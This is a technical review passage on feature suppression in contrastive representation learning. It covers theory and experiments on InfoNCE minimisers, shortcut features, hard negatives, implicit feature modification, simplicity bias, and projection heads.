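The definitions also apply to several features taken together, and an encoder can suppress each feature without suppressing the combination. The toy's hue and direction are two independent, evenly distributed angles. An encoder could add them and embed the photograph at the resulting angle. For any fixed hue, the embeddings still fill the circle evenly, so the encoder suppresses hue, and it suppresses direction for the same reason. But it doesn't suppress the pair, because anyone who knows the hue can subtract it from the embedding's angle to recover the direction.

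If an encoder suppresses a feature by Robinson and colleagues' definition, no classifier can recover that feature from the embedding alone. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* uses a weaker test, which counts a target feature as suppressed if the best linear predictor makes any error. For example, an encoder could map the toy's direction θ to the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). No linear function of these coordinates predicts cos 2θ, which records whether the toy points along one axis of the picture or across it. The encoder suppresses this feature by the linear test but distinguishes it by Robinson and colleagues' definition. Experiments with linear readouts can therefore show that a feature is hard to use, but not that it is missing from the embedding.

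### Two encoders at the same minimum

Robinson and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows that, for any feature j, there is one encoder that suppresses j and another that distinguishes it, and both minimise InfoNCE in the limit of infinitely many negatives. The proof assumes that each feature is uniformly distributed on a sphere of the same dimension as the embedding sphere, and that two different images never produce the same view.

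The proof generalises the toy example by constructing one encoder for each feature. Encoder k maps each view to the value of feature k in the image it came from. This is possible because no view belongs to two images. The encoder is perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform, so by Wang and Isola's theorem no encoder can do better on either part of the loss.

Encoder j distinguishes feature j because it maps each value to its own point. Any other encoder k suppresses feature j, because its embedding contains only feature k, which is independent of feature j. These encoders have equal loss, so uniformity doesn't favour one over another. Nor does it ensure that the encoder keeps at least one of the two features in usable form, since an encoder that adds the toy example's two angles also reaches the minimum loss.

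*Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* restates the proposition under the heading that the uniformity loss causes feature suppression. That claim is stronger than what the proof shows, because uniformity permits both encoders that suppress the feature and encoders that distinguish it.

### How far the tie depends on the assumptions

The proof uses infinitely many negatives to identify the minimum, but the single-feature encoders have equal losses for any number of negatives, as in the toy example.

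The uniform features look more restrictive. A colour with ten possible values can't fill a sphere, and real features are rarely independent. If colour and shape are correlated, an encoder that outputs colour reveals something about shape. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, avoid this assumption by shuffling. They start from any encoder of N images and any task that divides the images into two equal classes. If no two images share a view, they can reassign the embeddings among the images without raising the loss, as in the earlier swap of a dog and a lorry. Some reassignment leaves a linear classifier with an error of at least

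$$
\frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d \log N}{N}}\right)
$$

where d is the dimension of the embedding. A linear classifier has only about d numbers to adjust, too few to fit a random division of a much larger set of images. With 128 dimensions and ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, the square root is about 0.04, so the error is close to chance unless the constant, which the result leaves unspecified, is large. For unit-length embeddings, the argument also needs every image to go through the same set of random alterations, as it does in SimCLR.

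Both results require that images never share a view. The theory of overlapping views from the section on same-class images assumes roughly the opposite, so Saunshi and colleagues tested which assumption is closer to practice. For each CIFAR-10 class, they trained a ResNet-18 on the 5,000 training images to identify which image a view came from. Its accuracy on new views averaged more than 99.5% across the ten classes. Standard augmentations therefore leave almost every image identifiable, even among others of its class.

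In the proof, an encoder that records only colour still minimises the loss when colour distortion is used as an augmentation. Even if the distortion changes a photograph's colours completely, the encoder can output the original colour as long as the photograph is still recognisable. Colour distortion works in practice because real networks don't find that solution easily. The result therefore depends most on the assumption that the encoder can be any function.

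### Lower loss, worse shape

Robinson and colleagues checked whether networks trained on two datasets show the same conflict. Trifeature, by Hermann and Lampinen, has 100,000 images, each showing a single object with one of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures, in every combination. STL-digits puts nine copies of a handwritten digit over a photograph from STL-10. Robinson and colleagues trained ResNet-18 encoders with SimCLR, 33 on Trifeature and 7 on STL-digits, varying the temperature and the difficulty of the negatives. On Trifeature they left out the colour distortion and greyscale augmentations so that both views kept the object's colour.

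Across the encoders, a lower InfoNCE loss went with better readout of colour and digits but worse readout of shape, texture and the objects in the STL-10 photographs. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the encoders probably used colour and digits as shortcuts.

This result qualifies Wang and Isola's finding that low losses go with good performance, which came from tasks with well-tuned augmentations. Trifeature has three possible tasks, and a lower loss goes with better performance on only one of them. The link holds when the features that lower the loss are also the ones the later task needs.

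Some of the correlation may come from how Robinson and colleagues measured the loss. They computed it at temperature 0.5 for every encoder, to make the values comparable. Training at that temperature minimises exactly this loss, but training at a much lower one minimises a different loss, so the low-temperature encoders would tend to have higher measured losses whatever they had learned.

In *Learning the Unlearned*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) later trained ResNet-18 encoders on Trifeature and on CIFAR-MNIST, which attaches a handwritten digit to each CIFAR-10 image as a fourth colour channel. They compared SimCLR with MoCo-v2, which adds several of SimCLR's improvements to MoCo.

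| Feature | SimCLR readout | MoCo-v2 readout |
|---|---|---|
| Trifeature: colour | 100% | 100% |
| Trifeature: texture | 92% | 99% |
| Trifeature: shape | 44% | 85% |
| CIFAR-MNIST: digit | 99% | 98% |
| CIFAR-MNIST: object | 10% | 77% |

Chance is 10% in every row. SimCLR lost the CIFAR-10 objects entirely but kept some information about shape. MoCo-v2 did much better on the same images with the same kind of loss. The methods differ in several ways, so we can't tell from the table why MoCo-v2 did better, but the table shows that the dataset alone doesn't determine which features a model keeps.

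### Why harder negatives exchange one feature for another

Robinson and colleagues made the contrastive task harder in two ways, by lowering the temperature and by using hard negative sampling. The second method, from their earlier work, favours negatives that resemble the anchor, and a parameter β sets how strongly it favours them.

On Trifeature, an easy task (high temperature or small β) produced encoders whose features predicted colour well and shape and texture poorly. A hard task reversed this. On STL-digits, a harder task improved the prediction of objects and worsened that of digits. When the task was too easy, the encoder's features predicted objects less accurately after training than they had with random starting weights.

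Their Proposition 2 explains the exchange. If the anchor, its positive and all its negatives always share the same colour, even if that colour varies between batches, then every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses colour.

This happens because each colour now presents a separate contrastive problem. Among red images, the loss is lowest when their embeddings fill the whole sphere evenly, and the same is true of blue images. An encoder that achieves this for every colour gives all colours the same distribution of embeddings, which is the definition of suppression. Uniformity within each colour therefore requires the encoder to suppress colour, rather than merely permitting it.

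A low temperature approximates this situation without anyone sorting the images. Suppose the encoder groups Trifeature images mainly by colour. In a batch of 512 images, an anchor has 1,022 negatives, of which about 102 share its colour. If those have similarity 0.8 to the anchor and the rest have 0, the same-coloured negatives receive 35% of the push at temperature 0.5 and 99.7% at temperature 0.1. The encoder must then use shape or texture to separate them, and it gains little from keeping the colours apart. In practice the shift away from colour stops short of the proposition's extreme, because once the encoder relies less on colour, the hardest negatives no longer all share the anchor's colour.

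This also fits the MultiDigits experiments, where a low temperature kept the small digit partly readable.

Zhang and colleagues use the exchange deliberately in *Learning the Unlearned*, the source of the same-cluster negatives mentioned earlier. They train an encoder, cluster its embeddings, and train a new encoder with negatives from the anchor's cluster only. After several stages, they concatenate the outputs of all the encoders, so whatever an early encoder learned stays available even if a later one suppresses it.

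The number of stages is limited because each combination of clusters must contain enough images to fill a batch. A dataset of 90,000 images with batches of 512 can support about 175 combinations, which allows two rounds of sorting into ten clusters but not three. The method also needs a separate encoder for every stage.

### Implicit feature modification

Robinson and colleagues wanted a single encoder that learned new features without losing old ones. Their method, implicit feature modification, makes the positive harder to recognise by shifting the embeddings, which is simpler than removing a feature from the image.

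Let v be the anchor's embedding, with similarity p to its positive and n₁ to n_M to its negatives. Suppose an adversary can move each of the other embeddings by up to ε to raise the loss as much as possible. The gradient of the loss points along v for each negative and along −v for the positive, so the adversary does best by moving every negative by εv and the positive by −εv. Since v has length one, this raises each nᵢ by ε and lowers p by ε.

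The loss after the attack is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\varepsilon} = -\log \frac{e^{(p-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(p-\varepsilon)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{(n_i+\varepsilon)/\tau}} = \log\left(1 + e^{2\varepsilon/\tau} \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{(n_i-p)/\tau}\right)
$$

The exponents p/τ and nᵢ/τ are the logits, the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. The attack lowers the positive's logit by ε/τ and raises each negative's logit by the same amount. This takes two lines of code and no extra computing time. Training minimises the average of the ordinary loss and the loss computed from the altered logits.

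The right-hand form shows that the attack is equivalent to including each negative e^(2ε/τ) times. With ε = 0.1, that is about 1.5 times at temperature 0.5 and 7.4 times at 0.1. In the example from the introduction, with a positive at 0.9 and three negatives at 0.1, the ordinary loss has almost no gradient at temperature 0.1. The attack makes that gradient about seven times as large, so the encoder keeps learning from pairs that it already matches confidently, possibly because it uses a shortcut.

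The attack may avoid this trade-off because, unlike lowering the temperature, it doesn't change the relative weights of the negatives. On Trifeature, with ε = 0.1, it improved the readout of colour, shape and texture at temperatures of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5. On STL-digits, it improved the readout of objects only slightly, but didn't harm that of digits.

The gains on ordinary images were small. On ImageNet-100, MoCo-v2 scored 80.4%, and adding implicit feature modification raised this to 81.1% at ε = 0.05 and 80.7% at ε = 0.2. The differences are larger than the variation between training runs, but nobody had established which shortcut, if any, was limiting the original encoder's performance.

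Robinson and colleagues also trained encoders on chest scans of 9,180 people from a study of chronic lung disease. They used a linear readout to predict how much air each person could breathe out in one second. The share of variance it explained (R²) rose from 0.566 to 0.615 at ε = 0.1. Training on the attacked loss alone produced about half of that gain. Other outcomes barely changed. For one type of emphysema, accuracy was 55.7% with the ordinary loss and between 54.9% and 56.3% with the method, depending on ε. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that not every improvement was statistically significant.

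They don't recommend the method for pixel-level shortcuts, and the formula suggests why. Each extra random bit halves the number of matching negatives, so counting every negative 7.4 times makes up for at most three bits. The method also gives no direct way to identify which feature the attack has removed. Zhang and colleagues object that adversarial methods of this kind don't guarantee that an encoder keeps what it has already learned. The theory provides no such guarantee, but none of the three Trifeature features got worse in the experiments.

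### Encoders that can't use every cue

The encoders in Proposition 1 can compute any function. Saunshi and colleagues use an example to show how much changes when encoders are more limited. Each input is a list of numbers that are either +1 or −1, and its label depends only on the first few. Augmentation leaves those few unchanged and multiplies the rest by a random factor between 0 and 1. This shrinks the irrelevant numbers but keeps their signs, so an encoder that can compute signs recovers the whole list from any view. A linear encoder can't compute signs, so if it uses an irrelevant number, its outputs for two views of the same input differ, and the loss penalises the difference.

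| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, using the relevant numbers | 4.939 | 100% |
| Ideal, using irrelevant numbers | 4.939 | 50% |
| Small neural network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| The same, with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The two ideal encoders have equal loss, as Proposition 1 states. Among the trained encoders, the linear one has the highest loss and the best accuracy. The two neural networks have the same design and almost the same loss, but their accuracy differs by 15 points, so details of training also affect accuracy.

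Saunshi and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 after adding a few pseudorandom pixels that identified each image. Two flexible architectures, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, reached a much lower loss than a ResNet-18, but their readout accuracy was close to chance. The ResNet-18 did not use the pixels and classified well. Its convolutional layers detect patterns that can appear anywhere in an image, which makes scattered single pixels hard to use. This protection depends on the cue, since convolutional layers can easily detect the random bits that Chen, Luo and Li used, which filled whole channels.

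HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, turn this idea into a guarantee. They divide the data into clusters that the available encoders can separate but can't split further without separating views of the same image. When the clusters are about equal in size, a linear readout's error is at most roughly α/β, where α is the chance that the two views in a positive pair fall in different clusters. β measures how hard it is to split a cluster, as the disagreement between paired views relative to that between random ones. The guarantee applies to a spectral loss that is easier to analyse than InfoNCE.

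Parulekar, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *InfoNCE Loss Provably Learns Cluster-Preserving Representations*, proved a result for InfoNCE itself, with any finite number of negatives. Their encoder outputs d values, each +1 or −1, so an embedding is a corner of a d-dimensional cube. Each value is computed by a function from a limited class. They assume that the views within a cluster are intertwined, meaning that any function in the class that separates two dog images must also separate some dog image from one of its own views. Views of different dog images don't have to coincide, so the assumption is compatible with the test in which a network identified almost every image.

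If the temperature is low enough, d is greater than 3, and some available encoder keeps every cluster together and uses all corners equally often, then the minimisers of InfoNCE are exactly the encoders that do both. Splitting the dogs would worsen alignment. Giving the same answer d times would keep the clusters together but leave most corners empty, so uniformity rules it out. In this setting, uniformity helps preserve useful features. Parulekar and colleagues also show that the limit on the encoder is essential, because for some datasets that meet their conditions, an unrestricted encoder can minimise the loss and still leave a later classifier with an error of at least 50%.

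Their guarantee for later tasks requires exactly 2ᵈ clusters, one for each corner. With more clusters, several encoders can again tie for the lowest loss. Suppose images have five independent yes-or-no features, all of which survive augmentation, and the encoder can compute each one. These features divide the images into 32 equal clusters. An encoder with four outputs can record any four of the features, and each choice maps every cluster to a single corner and uses all 16 corners equally. By the same theorem, all five choices minimise the loss, and each discards a different feature.

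A perfectly even encoder doesn't exist when there are fewer clusters than corners. For that case, Parulekar and colleagues prove the weaker result that an encoder can't minimise the loss if it is close to even but splits a cluster. But their proof requires a number of negatives that grows at least as fast as 2ᵈ in the embedding dimension d, which is infeasible for 128 dimensions.

Changing the loss doesn't remove the need for such limits. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* proves that its loss recovers the d features that best survive augmentation, provided that the next feature survives clearly less well. If colour and shape both survive perfectly and the embedding lacks room for every feature that does, there is no such gap and the theorem doesn't apply. In the paper's simulation, two classes formed curves in two coordinates, and another 16 coordinates contained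 only noise. In a single run, a nearest-neighbour classifier scored 58.0% on SimCLR's embeddings and 85.3% on those from the new loss.

### When distortion lowers the loss

In Proposition 1, no encoder has a lower loss than the useful one. Zaliaduonis and colleagues describe a case in which an encoder that represents the data faithfully has a higher loss than another encoder. They assume that each image has a hidden position on a sphere, and they call an encoder faithful if it recovers these positions up to a rotation or reflection.

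Their diversity condition requires that any image's positive could land anywhere on the hidden sphere, although nearby positions may be much more likely. When positives follow a standard bell-shaped distribution over the whole sphere, every encoder that minimises the loss is faithful. The condition fails if some hidden factor never changes between views, as with any perfectly shared feature.

A hidden position can be written as (u, v), where both views share u but v varies. If an encoder shrinks v by a factor λ slightly below 1 and rescales the result to length one, paired views move closer together, because they differ only in v. This improves alignment by an amount proportional to 1 − λ. The embeddings are no longer spread perfectly evenly, but a perfectly even spread minimises the uniformity loss, so a small departure from it barely raises that loss. When λ is close to 1, the increase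 is smaller than the gain in alignment, so the distorted encoder has a strictly lower total loss than any faithful one.

Suppose u and v each account for half of a position's squared length, and two views have similarity 0.9. Halving v raises their similarity to 0.96. The loss therefore favours using more of the embedding for features that both views share exactly, whether an animal's species or a watermark, and less for features that augmentation changes.

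Zaliaduonis and colleagues trained encoders on points from an ordinary three-dimensional sphere, holding one coordinate fixed between views. They transformed the points in several ways and compared a generic network with encoders whose structure matched the transformation. Their R² measures how well a linear map recovers the hidden positions.

| Transformation | Generic network: loss | Generic network: R² | Matched encoder: loss | Matched encoder: R² |
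|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.709 | 0.06 | 6.058 | 0.99 |
| Linear | 5.708 | 0.05 | 6.043 | 0.99 |
| Rotation in patches | 5.850 | 0.25 | 6.222 | 0.88 |
| Spiral | 5.949 | 0.72 | 6.075 | 1.00 |

In every row, the encoder with the higher loss recovers the positions better. When all coordinates varied between views, the generic network scored at least 0.99 on all these transformations. In a similar test with ten hidden dimensions and a linear transformation, fixing just one dimension reduced R² from 0.97 to 0.02. Despite a low R², the network may have kept the shared coordinate but bent it around the sphere in a way that a linear map can't undo.

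Zaliaduonis and colleagues also derived a corrected loss whose negatives share the anchor's fixed factor. Faithful encoders do minimise this loss, but so do other encoders, because nothing in it pushes apart images with different values of that factor. In the same experiments, the generic network trained with this loss reached an R² of 0.60 to 0.65.

An experiment on CIFAR-10 compared a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and a plain network that treats the image as an unstructured list of numbers, all with about 11 million weights. The ResNet-18 had the best readout and the plain network the worst under all three sets of augmentations. The gap was much wider without cropping than with the full set. This fits the theory, though CIFAR-10 has no known hidden positions to check against.

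A suitable architecture can narrow the choice between minimisers, but it may still favour the wrong feature. Robinson and colleagues' Trifeature encoders were also ResNet-18s, and they represented texture better than shape at every setting of temperature and β.

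## Subclasses learned and then lost: the bias of training towards simple features

Even with a suitable architecture, many encoders usually have the same loss, and training produces only one of them. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss. On many problems it ends at a simple solution even when more complicated ones fit the data equally well, a tendency called simplicity bias. This often helps, because simple solutions tend to work on new data. Xue and colleagues argue that in contrastive learning the bias also contributes to class collapse and feature suppression.

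### A model of dogs, cats and backgrounds

Their theory represents each photograph of a dog or cat from the introduction as a list of numbers. One number is φ₁ for a dog and −φ₁ for a cat, and another is φ₂ for a fluffy animal and −φ₂ for one that isn't fluffy. The remaining features describe backgrounds. One might be positive for grass and negative for forest, and another positive for a sofa and negative for a carpet. Only one background feature is nonzero in each photograph. Every view also has random noise in one of a very large number of extra coordinates. In the basic version, augmentation keeps all the features and redraws the noise.

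The encoder is linear, so each of its p outputs is a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant. Nothing scales the outputs to length one. Training minimises the spectral contrastive loss, the same substitute for InfoNCE that HaoChen and Ma used:

$$
\mathcal{L} = -2\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,x^+)\ \text{positive}}\left[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x,x^-\ \text{independent}}\left[\left(f(x)\cdot f(x^-)\right)^2\right]
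$$

The first part pulls positive pairs together, and the second penalises any similarity between random pairs, whether positive or negative. If both views of every photograph have the same embedding, the loss depends only on the matrix S, which holds the average product of each pair of outputs:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \operatorname{tr}(S^2) - 2\operatorname{tr}(S) = \|S - I\|^2 - p
$$

An encoder reaches the minimum, −p, when every output has a mean square of 1 and the average product of any two different outputs is zero. This requirement is weaker than an even spread over a sphere, but it leads to the same kind of tie, because any p uncorrelated features that survive augmentation can fill the p outputs.

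Among the minimisers of the loss, Xue and colleagues choose the one with the smallest norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. They examine what it has learned, using it as a stand-in for the simple solution that gradient descent is likely to find.

### Collapse on new photographs

Every minimiser of the supervised version of the loss gives all training views of dogs one embedding and all training views of cats another, much as in the simplex result for the usual supervised loss. But this result covers only the training photographs, and Xue and colleagues prove that some minimisers still let a linear classifier separate fluffy from non-fluffy animals almost perfectly on new ones.

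Such an encoder gives some weight to fluffiness, then cancels the effect on each training view with a weight on that view's own noise coordinate. A new photograph has different noise, so its fluffiness isn't cancelled and shows up in the embedding. Each training view needs its own cancelling weight, so with 5,000 views, and noise as strong as the fluffiness feature, a fluffiness weight of 1 adds 5,001 to the squared norm of the weights.

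The minimum-norm solution avoids this increase in norm by giving fluffiness no weight. No linear classifier on its embeddings can therefore identify fluffy animals better than chance, even in new photographs. This exact result assumes that fluffiness averages zero over the dataset. If it doesn't, a little weight remains, but it shrinks as the number of training views grows.

### The rise and fall of subclass accuracy

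To see what happens during training, Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with the standard supervised contrastive loss, using only the 20 broad classes as labels. They then used a linear readout to test whether its embeddings of new images distinguished all 100 finer classes.

Accuracy on the finer classes rose for about 200 passes through the data, then fell to a low value. Before the decline, the readout's accuracy on some of them, such as roads and rockets, was near 80%. Accuracy on the broad classes never fell, so someone who monitored only accuracy on the labels used in training would have seen steady improvement.

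The linear model suggests one way this could happen. Suppose the fluffiness number is 2 for fluffy animals and 0 for others, so its average is 1, and the dog–cat number is 1 or −1. The weights start out tiny, so the part of the loss that pulls classmates together dominates at first and strengthens whatever is large in the class averages. Dogs and cats have the same average fluffiness, and the direction that combines this average with the constant grows at twice the rate of the direction that separates dogs from cats. By the time the dog–cat weight has grown tenfold, the weight along the combined direction has grown a hundredfold. The encoder therefore acquires a fluffiness weight because of the average, but that weight also makes it respond to differences in fluffiness.

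As the weights grow, the part of the gradient that penalises similarity between random pairs catches up with the part that pulls members of the same class together. Differences in fluffiness increase the penalty, and the pull does not reward them, so the fluffiness weight shrinks again. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, all four kinds of animal were well separated after 45 passes, but the fluffy and non-fluffy members of each class later merged. The fluffiness weight peaked almost exactly when the two parts of the gradient became equally strong.

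Xue and colleagues proved that the weight rises if the shared direction outgrows the class difference. They support the fall only with this sketch and the experiments. If the sketch is right, the repulsion between embeddings helps remove subclasses in supervised training rather than protecting them, and a short training run can produce a better encoder for fine distinctions than a long one.

### Five features for three outputs

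Without labels, the same bias towards small weights can suppress the class itself. The basic theorem on feature suppression applies to encoders with too few outputs to represent all the features. A feature with variance s needs a squared weight of 1/s to give an output a mean square of 1, so features that vary more need smaller weights.

In an example with four features and an encoder with three outputs, a constant output is a fifth candidate, because the loss doesn't subtract averages and an output that is 1 for every image satisfies it. Each kind of background appears in half the photographs, which halves its variance.

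| Candidate | Variance | Squared weight needed | In the minimum-norm solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Fluffy or not | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Grass or forest | 0.9 | 1.11 | Yes |
| Sofa or carpet | 0.8 | 1.25 | No |
| Dog or cat | 0.64 | 1.56 | No |

The smallest squared norm for any set is about 3.11. Replacing grass or forest in that set with dog or cat raises it to 3.56. Both encoders reach the minimum loss of −3 and satisfy the condition on S exactly, so the spread of their embeddings does not favour the one that recognises dogs.

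A fourth output would encode the sofa or carpet, and only a fifth would encode the animals. In general, keeping K features takes K + 1 outputs.

To check this prediction, Xue and colleagues also trained linear encoders by gradient descent. They kept the class feature's strength at 0.8, which gives it a variance of 0.64, and varied the strength of one background feature. Once the background feature's variance exceeded 0.64, the trained encoder's weight on the class feature dropped. When the two variances were equal, the encoder sometimes learned the class feature and sometimes the background feature.

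### When more outputs don't help

Enlarging the embedding had already failed to help with digits drifting across photographs. Xue and colleagues explain this with another theorem, in which they assume that augmentation leaves the background intact but slightly perturbs the features for species and fluffiness. They also assume so many possible backgrounds that almost certainly no two photographs share one, which for 1,000 photographs takes far more than a million backgrounds.

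The background alone now identifies every photograph, and it is identical in the two views. Any weight on the species would make the views' representations differ slightly. The minimum-norm solution therefore puts no weight on the species, however many outputs the encoder has.

Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, give a more general rule. They study encoders with r outputs that maximise agreement between views while keeping the outputs uncorrelated with one another, with mean zero and equal variance. The stability of a feature is the correlation between its values in the two views. At the optimum, the encoder's outputs span the r most stable uncorrelated functions of the input.

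A watermark that is unique to each photograph and survives augmentation can therefore fill the whole embedding, much as random bits can. With n photographs, there are n − 1 uncorrelated functions of the watermark that augmentation doesn't change, which is over a million for ImageNet. So adding outputs to the encoder can't help until it has as many as there are photographs.

Like the guarantee for Fisher contrastive learning, the rule requires a gap in stability between features. In the example with three outputs, every feature is perfectly stable, so the preference for small weights determines which ones are learned.

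Luthra and colleagues measure how much of a task an encoder preserves by B, the share of the task's label that the encoder's outputs can express. Suppose a yes-or-no label equals 0.6 times the second most stable function plus 0.8 times the ninth. An encoder with five outputs captures 0.6² = 0.36 of the label, and one with nine outputs captures all of it.

B also determines how the two classes lie in the embedding. Divide their combined variance along the line between their centres by the squared distance between the centres, and the result is

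$$
\frac{1-B}{2B}
$$

When variance is counted in all directions, the same ratio is (r − B)/(2B). With r = 128 outputs and B = 0.9, the earlier ratio is about 0.06 and this one is about 71. The classes are widely spread but easy to separate, as Luthra, Yang and Galanti had measured in encoders trained without labels.

On the 40 labelled attributes of CelebA, the formula closely predicted the variance between class centres over more than two orders of magnitude. The most recoverable attributes reached B close to 1 with a moderate number of outputs, but the average over all 40 stayed lower. For encoders pretrained on ImageNet, stable functions estimated from unlabelled pairs of views also reproduced B with a median error below 0.05. Unlabelled data can therefore be used to find what an encoder is likely to keep, with labels used only to check whether a particular task lies within it.

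The theory describes an ideal optimum with unlimited data and covers only balanced yes-or-no tasks. None of the tested encoders was trained with InfoNCE; they came from related methods that prevent collapse in other ways.

### Larger embeddings and combined losses

Where the problem is that the embedding is too small, a larger one should help. Xue and colleagues tested this by varying the width of a ResNet-18 trained without labels on CIFAR images with added channels of random bits. They used two bits for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100.

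| Encoder outputs | CIFAR-10: ten classes | CIFAR-10: animal or vehicle | CIFAR-100: 100 classes | CIFAR-100: broad classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 34.4% | 86.7% | 11.7% | 23.5% |
| 512 | 72.0% | 96.8% | 34.1% | 52.3% |
| 1,024 | 76.7% | 97.7% | 38.5% | 57.4% |

These networks are wider in every layer, and a wider network would probably do better on ordinary images too. Xue and colleagues made a more careful comparison by widening only the last block, from 32 outputs to 512. Accuracy on CIFAR-10's ten classes rose from 34.4% to 58.1%, about 63% of the gain from widening the whole network. On MNIST, larger embeddings helped when the images carried a few random bits but not when they carried 15, as the theorem about well-preserved features would suggest.

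Another remedy is to add the supervised loss, weighted by β, to the label-free loss, weighted by 1 − β.

In the linear model, the supervised part of the loss makes the class feature, dog or cat, more valuable than any feature that only distinguishes photographs. The constant and the class feature therefore take two of the three outputs, whatever their variances. The label-free part fills the third with the simplest remaining feature, which in the table is fluffiness. The combined loss thus keeps both the class and the subclass, although each loss alone would lose one of them.

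In the theory, this works for any fixed β between 0 and 1, whereas Lee and colleagues' mixed loss needs a minimum share of label-free training. But the guarantee for subclasses depends on their variance. If fluffiness had a variance of 0.85, grass or forest would take third place instead.

Xue and colleagues tested the combination on three datasets:

| Data and readout | Supervised loss | Label-free loss | Joint loss |
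|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 26.11% | – | 41.37% |
| MNIST with random bits, digits | – | 61.21% | 79.37% |
| CIFAR-100 with a random bit, 100 classes | 28.13% | 34.11% | 35.72% |
| CIFAR-100 with a random bit, broad classes | 61.10% | 52.32% | 63.94% |

The joint loss shows large gains when compared with whichever loss is prone to the failure in question. Where the table includes both of the other losses, the joint loss beats the better one by only 1.6 points on the finer classes and 2.8 on the broad ones. It also needs labels, which limits its use against shortcuts in unlabelled data.

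### Fisher contrastive learning on leukaemia images

*Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* keeps training label-free and changes the loss itself to

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \operatorname{tr}\left( (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \Sigma_B \right)
$$

Here Σ_W measures how much the two views of an image differ, Σ_B measures how much the images' average embeddings differ from one another, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable.

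The medical test concerned acute promyelocytic leukaemia, a rare blood cancer that can quickly cause fatal bleeding but is highly treatable if doctors recognise it in time. The researchers pretrained encoders on a public collection of about 10,000 white blood cell images, fine-tuned them with labels from 82 patients, and tested them on 24 others, half of whom had the disease.

The new loss led to a correct diagnosis for 18 of the 24 patients, compared with 16 for SimCLR and 17 for VICReg, a method that uses no negatives. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of patients, was 0.826 for the new loss, 0.715 for SimCLR and 0.799 for VICReg. A difference of one or two patients could easily be due to chance. The test also didn't identify any feature that SimCLR had suppressed, so it is weak evidence that the new loss prevents suppression.

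A shared cue can still score well under this loss. Suppose λ is 0.01 and two features each have a variance of 1 between images. A scanner artefact that is identical in both views adds 100 to the trace, while a cell-shape feature with a variance of 0.1 between views adds only about 9. If the embedding lacks room for both, this loss also favours the artefact.

### What the projection head discards

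*Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (Xue, Gan and colleagues, 2024) shows that the layer before the projection head can retain features that the final embedding has lost.

The simplest case is a network with a linear encoder and a linear head. In the minimum-norm solution, both layers scale each feature by the same amount, so a feature's weight after the head is the square of its weight before it. If two features have weights of 1 and 0.1 after the head, their weights before it are 1 and about 0.32. A weak feature is therefore easier to read from the encoder's output, but in this linear case, a feature that is completely missing after the head is also missing before it.

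A nonlinear encoder can keep a feature even when augmentation completely scrambles it and the loss penalises any trace of it in the embedding. Training shrinks the weights on that feature and raises the thresholds that a signal must exceed to pass through each layer. Once the signal no longer gets through the head, the loss stops depending on it, so reducing the loss no longer requires removing it from the encoder. The same argument applies to subclass features in supervised contrastive learning.

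This protection depends on the training settings. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, keeps weakening the leftover feature after the loss has stopped doing so. The effect is small at commonly used values, but strong weight decay removed the benefit in the experiments.

On CIFAR-100, Xue and colleagues trained with the broad labels and tested on the 100 finer classes. Readout accuracy was 36.0% before the projection head, 25.7% after it, and 21.8% for a network trained without a head. On the broad classes, the gap was much smaller, with 55.2% before the head and 53.6% after it.

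They also replaced the trained head with a fixed one that divides successive outputs by increasing powers of a constant. This raised accuracy on the finer classes from 21.8% to 30.2%. In training without labels on CIFAR-10 images overlaid with digits, the fixed and trained heads both raised digit accuracy from 77.0% to 97.3%. Unequal weighting seems to account for much of a projection head's effect, although a trained head still did better on CIFAR-100.

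### How much is due to gradient descent?

The theorems about collapse and suppression describe the minimum-norm solution. The claim that gradient descent reaches this solution is a conjecture, which Xue and colleagues support with experiments. Even for simpler problems of the same mathematical form, researchers disagree about whether gradient descent favours solutions with small norms or solutions with low rank, which use few independent directions. The theorems also concern linear encoders and a loss that practitioners rarely use. The rise and fall on CIFAR-100 is more direct evidence about practice, because it came from a deep network trained with the standard supervised loss.

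Simplicity bias also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses two-layer linear networks trained to predict given outputs. Ordinary gradient descent learns the components of the solution one by one, from largest to smallest, in time inversely proportional to their size, so a component a quarter as large takes four times as long. An idealised version of Muon, a newer optimiser, learns all components at the same speed, so the smaller component takes half as long as the larger one. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that Adam, another common optimiser, learns richer features than gradient descent and makes supervised networks more robust to spurious features. Both results suggest that changing the optimiser could change which features an encoder suppresses, though neither is about contrastive training.

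*Whence the Voice?* (2026) applies the idea to contrastive networks that locate sounds in video. When two objects make sounds at once, the one that initially matches the audio better can dominate training and suppress the weaker one. The method's thresholding step makes this bias worse by concentrating on the better match, which removes most of the gradient for the other source.

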